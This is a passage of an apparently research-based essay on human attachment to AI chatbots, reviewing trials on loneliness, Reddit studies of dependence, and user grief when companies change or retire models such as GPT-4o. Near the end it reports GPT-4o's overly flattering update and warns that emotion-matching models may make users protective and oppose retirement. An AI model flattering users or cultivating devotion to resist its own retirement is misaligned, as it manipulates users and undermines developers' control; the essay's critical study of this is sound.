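Seeking moral advice is also different from seeking comfort. A woman may ask ChatGPT whether she should report a colleague for stealing, and still pray when her son is in hospital. Zheng and colleagues did not measure attachment to God or to AI, so their results cannot show that chatbots are failing to replace God as a source of security. The results suggest that being religious does not keep people from relying on AI for guidance, and that for many believers the chatbot is one of many advisers.

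### Family habits and losses

Asking for advice is the closest these studies come to socialised correspondence, because people may learn the habit from a religious family or community. A proper test would survey pairs of people, such as students and their closest friends, about how they use chatbots. If Ruth is typical, secure people should resemble the other member of their pair more closely than insecure people do. The study would have to control for age and occupation, since two law students may use ChatGPT the same way only because they have the same essays to write.

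The gap in the evidence about loss is more important, because both kinds of compensation depend on timing. Xie and Pentina's interviews are little help, because they found most of their participants in a forum, and people who tried Replika after a breakup and deleted it a month later probably would not have been there. Like research on anxiety, research on loneliness often surveys people only once, as Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) did with 666 Chinese users of AI companions and other chatbots in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*.

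The study of older couples that Brown and Nesse used to examine religion would be a good model, because it began before the spouses' deaths and had a comparison group. A study of chatbots could use the same design and ask at each interview whom or what people had turned to on their worst recent day. If widowed people turned to chatbots more than the comparison group did, whether or not they had been securely attached beforehand, that would support situational compensation. If only the insecure ones did, dispositional compensation would be the better explanation.

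Researchers could get a quicker answer for breakups from chat histories. Users can export their ChatGPT conversations with the time of every message, as Wang and colleagues' participants did. Researchers could ask them when a relationship ended and count the personal messages in the weeks before and after. Leo's history should show a sudden rise, while a secure student's might show a smaller one that fades sooner.

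However, the researchers would need to have measured attachment before the breakup. Security with romantic partners can change a great deal within a year, so a student who seems anxious the week after his girlfriend leaves may have been fairly secure while they were together.

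## Do attached users gain confidence or withdraw from other people?

Suppose Leo, the student whose girlfriend left him, talks to a chatbot for an hour on a Friday evening and feels better. If the chatbot is a secure base for him, he should be more willing to go to a party and see more of his friends over the next month. If it is a substitute for his friends, he will stay in and see less of them. He could feel better in either case, so researchers have to find out what people do afterwards.

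So far there is little evidence that chatbots make people bolder or more sociable, and some evidence, mostly about assistants, that they make people slightly more withdrawn. But the researchers who ran these trials did not select people who were attached to a chatbot, and usually asked ordinary people to start or stop using one. Their results are therefore a better guide to the effects of regular use than to the effects of attachment.

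### Relief that doesn't build up

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and three colleagues, reports the experiments in which companions eased loneliness about as well as a stranger did. The chatbot's manner mattered a great deal. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect. Loneliness fell most after a single 15-minute conversation with one that was helpful, friendly and empathetic.

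In the week-long experiment, people talked to the friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day and felt less lonely after each session, but the relief did not build up over the week. The same pattern would also occur if the chatbot gave temporary relief without treating the cause of loneliness. If it acted as a secure base, loneliness should also fall over time, because comfort one evening should make it easier to call a friend the next day, and talking to the friend should reduce loneliness further. A week may be too short to show this effect.

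### Giving people a companion

The trial that compared a chatbot with a human peer lasted twice as long. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues recruited 296 first-semester university students, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. One group chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, another texted an unfamiliar first-year student, and the third wrote a single sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

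After two weeks, the students who had texted a peer were about 9% less lonely, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Those who had texted the chatbot, Sam, were no less lonely than before. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* notes that both groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day, so the number of messages does not explain the difference.

The start of university is a good time to look for the effects of a secure base, because students are in an unfamiliar place with many new people to meet. Sam's users had those opportunities and did not become less lonely. But few people become attached to anyone in two weeks, let alone to a chatbot researchers assigned to them. The peers may also have had a practical advantage. De Freitas suggests that a human peer can connect someone to a wider social network, and a fellow student can tell them where other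 students are having lunch.

In the six-week trial that left students feeling more connected to their university, users of the wellness-oriented companion also reported better wellbeing than students who received nothing. This is the best evidence that a chatbot can help people connect with others. The results may have been better than Sam's because a wellness app is supposed to improve how students live, whereas Sam was supposed to be a friend. But because the comparison group received nothing, researchers can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of taking part. A student who gets a free app and regular questions about her feelings may conclude that somebody at the university cares about her.

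In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or, in the comparison group, playing text-based word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. However, a trial of that size would often miss effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest benefit or harm.

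Participants who saw the companion as more humanlike said it had more effect on their dealings with family and friends. De Freitas includes this among the early signs of a secure base. The finding fits attachment theory, because an attachment figure has to seem alive. But the effect was self-reported, and people who think of a chatbot as a person may also be more likely to believe that it has changed them.

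### More personal conversations, more dinners alone

The largest trial, reported in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), tested almost exactly the question that Leo's Friday evening raises. Before it began, the researchers predicted that people would eat fewer meals alone and meet friends and relatives more often if talking to AI helps them cope, and would do the opposite if AI replaces human company.

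The trial included 12,365 French adults. The researchers asked half of them to talk about personal matters with an AI tool of their choice, such as ChatGPT, at least once a day for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual.

The results supported the idea that AI conversations replace contact with other people. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports that the conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, reduced life satisfaction, and led people to eat more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that people spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated the conversations pleasant.

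A trial this large can produce a clear result even when the effect is small. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person from the chatbot group would be lonelier than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, and few participants would notice a difference in themselves.

The comparison group was also free to use AI, so the trial measured the effect of extra personal conversations, not the effect of having AI at all. One of the researchers' hypotheses was that daily talk about personal concerns encourages rumination, or going over a problem repeatedly without resolving it. A woman who spends fifteen minutes every evening describing a quarrel with her sister may feel worse whether she types to ChatGPT or writes in a notebook. A third group writing about the same subjects in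 a diary would have helped test this.

ChatGPT might be worse than the notebook because it can reply that the sister is being unreasonable. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend.

### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Dolan (2026) reports in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that a browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices, and that those who kept to the full two weeks earned $80.

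The people who gave up AI for two weeks became about 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

Hardly any of this could have been about attachment. Most participants (84.4%) used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of their past chats were about relationships or personal reflection. Their written answers suggest a simpler explanation, that they asked other people for help when they didn't have AI. Asking for help can lead to more conversation. For example, a woman who calls her father about a dripping tap might talk to him for half an hour because he wants to know how she is.

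People can therefore withdraw from others without being attached to a chatbot. If a researcher finds that heavy users see less of their friends, those users may still be turning to the chatbot only for practical help, not companionship.

The result needs to be replicated. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found, and a fifth of the participants dropped out. Their main analysis differed from the one they had preregistered, though the two gave similar estimates. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and many people expect to feel better after a break from technology. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness remained (0.16 standard deviations). That makes sense if people had revived old friendships during the break, but it is odd if using AI makes them lonely.

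This trial probably included few attached users, because only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join. Someone who considers ChatGPT his closest friend might well have refused. Still, the French trial added AI conversations and the American trial removed AI, and in both, people spent more time with others when they used AI less. Together, they are better evidence than either trial alone that AI use replaces time with other people.

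### Are heavy users lonely to begin with?

Heavy use and loneliness also go together outside these trials, but it is harder to tell which causes which. The Star's *Generative AI* (2025) describes two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In one, about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The other was an automated analysis of almost 40 million conversations. More intensive use was associated with more loneliness and dependence.

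This finding is less conclusive than it sounds, even though the four-week study was a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as by text or by voice, but they did not randomly assign how much people used it. The heaviest users may have been the loneliest at the start. The conversation logs are also limited because they contain only what people typed to ChatGPT, not a record of their contact with other people.

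De Freitas points out that the four-week trial also had no group without AI. If everyone in such a trial became slightly lonelier between October and November, the cause might be the chatbot or the darker evenings. To tell which, the researchers would have to follow similar people who didn't use a chatbot during the same weeks.

A missing comparison group can also make a chatbot look more effective than it is. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness fell. People often join such a programme when they are unusually lonely, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway.

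A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can at least show which change came first. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Summarising their findings as a vicious circle, in which loneliness and chatbot use each lead to the other, may oversimplify them.

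*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* supports that summary less firmly, because the two directions of the link appeared on different measures. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. The broader measure is also more stable, so there may have been little change for chatbot use to predict. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

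Even when chatbot use comes before loneliness, it may not be the cause. A man who moves to a new city in January may start talking to a chatbot in March and feel lonelier in June, all because of the move. A panel study would be more informative if researchers also asked how much television people watched. If watching more television predicted loneliness equally well, the problem would probably be evenings alone at home, however people spent them.

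People who choose a companion app and keep using it are the most likely to be attached. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports on a study by Stanford researchers of more than 1,000 Character.AI users. Those who had few social ties and used the app to make virtual friends had lower wellbeing. But under the compensation hypothesis, people turn to a chatbot because others have failed them, so we would expect this pattern even if the app did no harm.

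### How comfort can lead to loneliness

Short-term relief and long-term loneliness are compatible. An experiment on relief compares how Leo feels before and after a conversation, and he can feel better afterward even if his life is lonely, which is what a panel study measures.

Loneliness, like hunger, prompts people to do something about it. Suppose Leo is lonely one evening and opens a chatbot instead of texting a friend. He soon feels better and has less reason to text anyone. After he has done this fifty times, his friends have stopped inviting him out, so he is lonelier before each conversation than he used to be. A researcher who compared his mood before and after each conversation would still record an improvement every time.

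Folk and Dunn similarly suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

Attachment theory starts from the same relief but predicts a better outcome, because a child who has calmed down goes back to playing. The difference may depend on why the person needed comfort. If Leo is afraid of going to a party, comfort makes it easier for him to go, but if he is lonely, it gives him less reason to. Chatbots might therefore help shy people socialise while making lonely people less inclined to. A trial could test this by recruiting both kinds of people and counting how often they went out, but the trials described here did not separate them.

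De Freitas offers another explanation for withdrawal, which is that users give the chatbot care they would otherwise give to people. A widower who feels guilty about leaving his chatbot companion alone all day may have less attention for his sister. De Freitas predicts that among users who seek equal comfort from their chatbots, those who feel more responsible for them will withdraw more from other people. If he is right, a chatbot that seems to need its user would be more isolating than one that only listens.

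In the Common Sense Media survey, a third of teenagers had at some point discussed a serious matter with an AI companion instead of a person. Some of these conversations may not have replaced conversations with people. A girl who tells a chatbot about her eating disorder might otherwise have told her mother, or she might have told nobody. In the second case, she may even use the chatbot to practise what to say to her mother.

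### What dependence looks like

Small average effects can hide a few people who do very badly. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the app because they were distressed or lonely, and some created a bot to act as the parent or partner they lacked.

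In 24 of the posts, teenagers described losing relationships or becoming more isolated, and in 16 they described giving up hobbies. One had stopped drawing and writing. Another no longer answered messages from the friend who had introduced them to the app. A third wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I like talking to bots more than real people now." A secure base should have the opposite effect. In 15 posts, teenagers described quitting and coming back, and some reinstalled the app whenever they felt low.

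In 18 posts, though, teenagers said they used the app less once they had more of a social life. One saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. Like the Replika user who lost interest when the lockdowns ended, these teenagers seem to have used the chatbot as a substitute they could give up when they found what they wanted.

Not everyone who feels addicted to a chatbot has a bond with it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own use as addictive, and sorted most of them by what the person was doing:

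| What the person was hooked on | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Making up stories and living in them | 125 |
| A relationship with the chatbot as friend, partner or family | 86 |
| Asking endless questions | 13 |

Only 38% of the classified entries were mainly about a relationship. Someone who stays up until 4 a.m. inventing a fantasy kingdom with a chatbot may neglect his friends as badly as someone in love with one, but attachment theory does little to explain his behavior.

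Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described being preoccupied with the chatbot, 32% described conflict with work, school or other activities, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. Difficulty managing emotions was about twice as common in entries about relationships (36%) as in those about stories (17%). One user remembered crying over the time they had spent on something imaginary, but carrying on because it felt good.

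The remedies that helped also differed between the two groups. Spending more time with people helped all four of the users with chatbot relationships who reported trying it, and none of the three storytellers. Hobbies and other creative outlets worked much better for the storytellers, and were described as helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Simply trying to stop helped 13 people and didn't help 15. These numbers are tiny, but it makes sense that people would need a replacement for whatever they used the chatbot for, whether friendship or storytelling.

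### How common is dependence?

Severe dependence appears to be uncommon, but Reddit posts can't establish whether it is. Namvarpour and colleagues found their posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", which favors posts about people in trouble. Their 318 posts came from 291 accounts on a forum with over 2.5 million members, but dividing accounts by members would not give a rate of dependence, because most members are not known to be teenagers and many dependent users never write about it. Shen and colleagues call cases "relatively rare" to explain why they looked on Reddit, but this is not a finding of their study.

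In Pew's survey, which gives a better sense of scale, only 4% of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship, and presumably most of them are not dependent. The proportion could be higher among teenagers, and Pew's question would miss people dependent on chatbots for stories.

The trials cannot settle the matter either. Suppose daily conversations made one person in a hundred lonelier by one standard deviation, a large change, and did not affect the other ninety-nine. Average loneliness would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, which would almost certainly not have been detected even in the French trial. Finding such people would take a random sample of users, questions about lost friendships and failed attempts to stop, and a second interview months later. Even a very low proportion would matter. If 1% of the American adults who use chatbots for companionship were severely dependent,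 that would be about 100,000 people.

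## What happens when the chatbot changes or is withdrawn?

People who rely on a chatbot can lose it overnight, because a company decides how it behaves and whether it keeps running. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, found 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed, restricted or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. Fifteen of these involved safety, the law or another company's rules. Eleven had commercial reasons, as when the maker of Moxie, a robot for young children, failed to raise enough money to continue. Five came from ordinary product development. (One change had two reasons.)

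These events also provide useful evidence about attachment, because grief is one of its markers. Until a chatbot changes or disappears, researchers can only ask users how they expect to feel about losing it.

### The main cases

| When | What the company did | Notice | What users still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika removed erotic roleplay | None | Their companion, without that feature |
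| Later in 2023 | Soulmate closed | About a week | Nothing |
| August 2025 | OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT | None for the removal | GPT-5, and within days GPT-4o again for paying users |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | About a month | The app, without open-ended chat |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 15 days | Their old chats, continued by newer models |

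Replika made the change after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, but Boles reports that adult subscribers in other countries also lost the feature, and some felt romantically rejected. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized".

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down. Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 of its users around that time. According to Do and colleagues' summary of her findings, many described the closure as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Some users organised digital funerals.

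ChatGPT is an assistant, so OpenAI may not have expected a similar reaction when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days and that OpenAI had it write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but the older models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025).

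Users protested the sudden removal of GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring it back for paying subscribers. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), he wrote that some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He called the removal a mistake, though the reason he gave was that users had depended on the old models in their work. VentureBeat reported that he also promised "plenty of notice" if GPT-4o was ever removed again.

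That notice came on 29 January 2026 and gave users 15 days. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If OpenAI counted free users, who could no longer choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher.

In its notice, OpenAI credited GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with improvements that GPT-4o's admirers had asked for, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A user who switched to GPT-5.1 on the day GPT-4o was withdrawn would have had it for less than four weeks.

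### What users wrote afterwards

De Freitas, Castelo and two colleagues compared the Replika change with the arrival of GPT-5 in *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. Boles reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. These increases were all larger for Replika, which is consistent with other evidence that people form stronger bonds with companion apps than with assistants.

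Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT used mental health terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". De Freitas adds that users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write this way and to want the old version back.

A post that mentions mental health does not always mean that its writer is getting worse. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular Reddit post in which a user described past help, saying GPT-4o had "helped me through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods".

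The rise in negative posts is also hard to interpret because different people may have been posting. Suppose a forum normally gets 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. If an update prompts 40 more negative posts from users who rarely post, the negative share rises to 38% even if nobody else's mood has changed. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are self-selected and tend to be heavy users, and that the study measured language rather than clinical symptoms.

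In the same paper's survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology but less than a pet. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) calls users' grief comparable to bereavement. That may be true of some users, but the comparison with pets suggests that most would grieve less than they would for a husband or a close friend.

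Do and colleagues studied more events and had a better way of ruling out other causes. For 19 of their 30 events, they analysed a total of 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, so that they would not mistake the effects of other events, such as a week of terrible news, for those of an update.

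After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These increases are small: if 20 in 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 22 would afterwards. The increase in suicidal thoughts is also uncertain, because the range of plausible values includes no increase. The software classified posts by their words and short phrases, so it may have misclassified a post in which a user wrote that OpenAI had killed her companion and she couldn't go on without him.

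The researchers mostly studied changes that had already provoked complaints, so the average update probably upsets people less. The increases were larger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or a kind of conversation. The odds of suicidal thoughts rose about 46% more after these changes than after others. This difference supports the idea that people were reacting to a lost relationship rather than to a general dislike of updates.

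Many complaints about losing GPT-4o, however, had little to do with a relationship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign to keep the model and found signs of a personal bond in 402 (27%). Other users missed a good writing tool or resented losing a choice they had paid for. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Wu examined 61,846 posts on X and also found that the campaign was partly about how OpenAI makes such decisions. Assuming that every protester was grieving a relationship would greatly exaggerate how many people were attached.

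### Protest, despair and moving on

If users were attached to a chatbot, their reactions to losing it should follow Bowlby's sequence of protest, despair and reorganisation. Davis and Granqvist add that even despair is useful, because it quiets distress once protest has failed.

The first phase was easy to see in August 2025, when users protested the loss of GPT-4o and OpenAI restored it. Protest alone doesn't show attachment, since people also campaign to save cancelled television series and discontinued chocolate bars. A user searching for the lost companion itself would be better evidence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote one who kept loading old conversations and letters into a chatbot to revive her, knowing that she would soon malfunction and be lost again. The user felt addicted to this "cyclical sequence of pain".

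The success of the first protest may have made the second loss harder. People high in attachment anxiety have often learned that enough protest eventually wins a response, and OpenAI confirmed this in August 2025 by giving in to users' demands. In February 2026, users had good reason to believe another campaign might work, but OpenAI withdrew the model as scheduled.

Some evidence suggests that distress fades. In the two weeks after a change, stress fell slightly each day from its initial peak, and anxiety and depression fell faster after changes that interrupted a relationship than after other changes. Users may have been giving up and adjusting, or the most upset people may have stopped visiting the forum. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several months to find out whether protest turns into despair and then into recovery.

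Recovery from losing a chatbot can be hard to recognise. A user who turns to a friend for comfort has clearly reorganised her life, as Bowlby described. A user who rebuilds the same character on another company's chatbot might be refusing to accept the loss, or might have lost very little. If he is content with the rebuilt character and stops adjusting it, he has probably kept what he cared about.

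### Believers who feel abandoned

Religious people can also feel that an attachment figure has left them. For long periods, Mother Teresa felt that God had left her. Like a chatbot user after an update, she could still speak to the one she missed, but she no longer felt the response she once had.

She could hope in a way that a chatbot user cannot. Someone who believes in an unchanging God can decide that he is still there and that his silence is a test, a mystery or her own fault. A ChatGPT user can't explain GPT-4o's absence in these ways, because she can look up the date it was retired.

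Some users nevertheless keep trusting their companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that many people think of their companion as separate from the company's software. When it turns cold, they say the real companion is still in there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer". A user who blames OpenAI for the coldness protects the companion they love from blame, much as a believer protects God by blaming herself for his silence.

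Blaming someone else probably protects users' self-esteem, but it may prolong the loss. The believer can do little except wait, pray or stop believing, while users can write to the company, sign petitions and look for ways around the safety system, all of which keep alive the hope of a reunion. This comparison rests on one famous life and on Reddit posts, so it suggests questions for researchers but doesn't show how believers and users generally behave.

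### The same name with a different character

When Soulmate closed, users lost their companions, whereas Replika's companions remained after its update, under the same names, but rejected users' advances. Psychologists call a loss that people can neither confirm nor rule out an ambiguous loss. Families experience something similar with dementia, when a woman may visit her husband every day and still miss him.

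But unlike the change in her husband, a change to a chatbot is a company's decision, and the company can reverse it. This makes it reasonable for a user to hope to get the old chatbot back, since OpenAI did restore GPT-4o once, but it also makes that hope harder to give up. Thousands of other users lose the same chatbot on the same day, so someone online always has a new idea for getting it back.

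Poonsiriwong and colleagues read roughly 800 posts about such endings and concluded that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who thought it final were more likely to accept it. Their table of results weakens this conclusion, because it lists getting stuck trying to fix the problem as a common response to every type of ending, including losses users considered permanent and endings they had chosen themselves.

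A chatbot can also change in the middle of a conversation. In late September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had picked. Wu describes this as part of the dispute over GPT-4o. OpenAI made the switch for safety, and the other model may well have given better answers. But a user who regarded GPT-4o as a safe haven could have lost access to it when she was most upset, which is when an attachment figure matters most according to attachment theory.

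These changes give some evidence about which part of a chatbot users find irreplaceable. Replika's companions kept their names, but that wasn't enough for users who described them as "someone else". One ChatGPT user, who had created a family of characters with GPT-4o, realised that under GPT-5 they would have the same memories but "wouldn't be the same beings". Another user had moved a companion to a different service without any such worry: "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." GPT-4o's retirement could therefore cause the first user grief but only briefly inconvenience the second.

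An experiment could test whether users miss the way GPT-4o behaved or the particular model they believed they were talking to. OpenAI still offers some versions of GPT-4o to software developers, though Wu notes that the last version used in ChatGPT is not among them. Researchers could let grieving users talk to either one of these versions or a newer model instructed to imitate GPT-4o, without saying which. If the imitation comforted people just as well, they were missing a way of talking that other models can reproduce. If it comforted them only until they learned what it was, they were attached to something they considered unique, as attachment in the strict sense requires.

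### Who should suffer most?

The compensation hypothesis predicts that a change will be worst for people who turned to the chatbot because human attachment figures had failed them or died. Ruth, the widow who talked to ChatGPT at night, might be upset by a colder model in the first month after her husband's death but barely notice it a year later. She also has a daughter to call. Leo, the student who worried constantly that his girlfriend would leave him, trusts fewer people, so losing the chatbot would be harder on him.

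The correspondence hypothesis, by contrast, predicts how people will react. Leo would take the change personally and wonder what he did to make the chatbot lose interest in him. An avoidant user would say that it was only software. He might believe it, so researchers would need to check whether he sleeps worse or drinks more, as well as ask how he feels.

No study of these events tested either prediction by measuring people's attachment and friendships beforehand. De Freitas told Boles that he does not know how much of the reaction is due to individual differences, such as having fewer friends offline. He suspects that both these differences and the apps' design matter. He found that users who called the chatbot a partner were more distressed, but this doesn't settle the question. Both the distress and the word "partner" come from what people wrote at the time, and someone who is distressed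 is more likely to describe what they have lost as a partner.

Do and colleagues tested whether changes affecting children, teenagers or people with health problems caused more distress, and found no clear difference. This is only weak evidence about compensation, because they defined vulnerability by age and health, not by whether people were unhappy or lacked friends. With only 19 events, they could also have missed a real difference.

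When a company announces a model's retirement in advance, researchers have a good opportunity to test how losing it affects users. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice in January 2026, which was enough time to ask a few thousand GPT-4o users about their attachment to other people, their friendships and any recent losses. Researchers could then have asked how they were doing a week, a month and six months after the model was withdrawn, and compared them with users of a model that was staying. The study of widowhood and religion was convincing because it also began before the loss, in that case the deaths of spouses.

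### How should a company make the change?

Warning people that a chatbot will change or be withdrawn lets them say goodbye, save what they want and arrange other support. In *No Time to Say Goodbye* (2026), Kim, Choi and colleagues had 26 people talk to an AI companion, then ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned felt less loss. The difference was large, but estimates from such small groups are unreliable, and a companion someone meets in an experiment is very different from one they have confided in for two years.

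The Reddit data are less encouraging. Do and colleagues found no clear difference in immediate distress whether or not companies had explained the changes in advance, although depression worsened more over the following two weeks when companies hadn't explained them adequately. They counted Soulmate's one week of notice as adequate, so their comparison can't show what effect longer notice would have.

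OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after everyone else lost it. The company also offers large organisations and schools temporary access to some older models while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Giving an office time to rewrite its instructions is sensible, but a man who has talked to the same model every night since his divorce also needs time.

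**Continued access.** A transition period helps only if people believe it will end. When Altman restored GPT-4o in 2025, he said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to support it. This gave attached users a reason to keep using it rather than get used to something else. It would have been kinder to set an end date several months away and offer the old and new models side by side until then, so that users could move one kind of conversation at a time.

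When Inflection turned to business customers, it gave users of its assistant Pi a tool for exporting their conversations, and Moxie's maker released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working. After changes that came without practical help such as export, refunds or continued access, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose about 49% more than after changes that came with it. The true figure could be much smaller or larger, and companies that offered help may also have treated their users better in other ways.

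Users can reread exported conversations occasionally, as a widow might reread her husband's letters, or use them to repeatedly recreate the chatbot they lost. The user caught in a "cyclical sequence of pain" was recreating the chatbot. This isn't a good reason to withhold exports, because users wrote half of those conversations and most probably won't use them this way.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that no major companion platform has designed a deliberate ending, so they sketched some themselves. Their companion looks like a cloud, to suggest from the start that it will not last. When a user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the companion suggests ending the relationship. It then reviews what the user has practised and encourages them to write to a real person. For changes the company makes, they recommend a "sunset mode" in which the chatbot can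 talk about the upcoming change.

They have not tested any of these designs. They suggest letting users choose the ending because people who left by their own decision seemed to move on more easily. One such user credited a companion with giving them the confidence to come out as transgender, then left because they did not want to waste their new life "hiding in a digital space". A secure base should support this kind of independence. However, people who decide to leave are probably readier to do so than people whose companion disappears, so having the choice may not have made moving on easier.

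A farewell could also make matters worse. If the companion says how much it will miss the user, she may feel that she is abandoning someone who is about to die. OpenAI presented GPT-4o's eulogy as part of a product launch, and the eulogy became one of the campaigners' grievances. It would be safer to start with an optional last conversation in which the chatbot states plainly what is ending and when, and asks who else the user can talk to. A company retiring a model could test this by offering it to a random half of its users and asking all users a month later how they are.

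### Should users' love keep a model running?

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. In a post that November, which Wu reproduces, an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon".

Many people will love a model that tells them what they want to hear, so their love is poor evidence that it is good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model designed to match users' emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists a tendency to make users protective of the companion among the traits that could cause harm. Attachment theory gives another reason not to take attachment as a sign of good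 treatment, since children become attached even to parents who treat them badly. If a company kept every model that had devoted users, it would be rewarding whatever made them devoted, including flattery.

But devotion to a model isn't evidence of harm either. People who said GPT-4o had helped them through a depression may have been right, and an adult can reasonably prefer a warm chatbot to a cleverer one. When a model is retired, some users will move to a companion app with weaker safeguards. OpenAI responded by letting users adjust the warmth of its newer models. This is the right approach if a model can be warm without flattering people, because users then lose only the flattery, which was bad for them. Some will still say the newer models aren't the same, and no setting will satisfy those who were attached to GPT-4o in particular.

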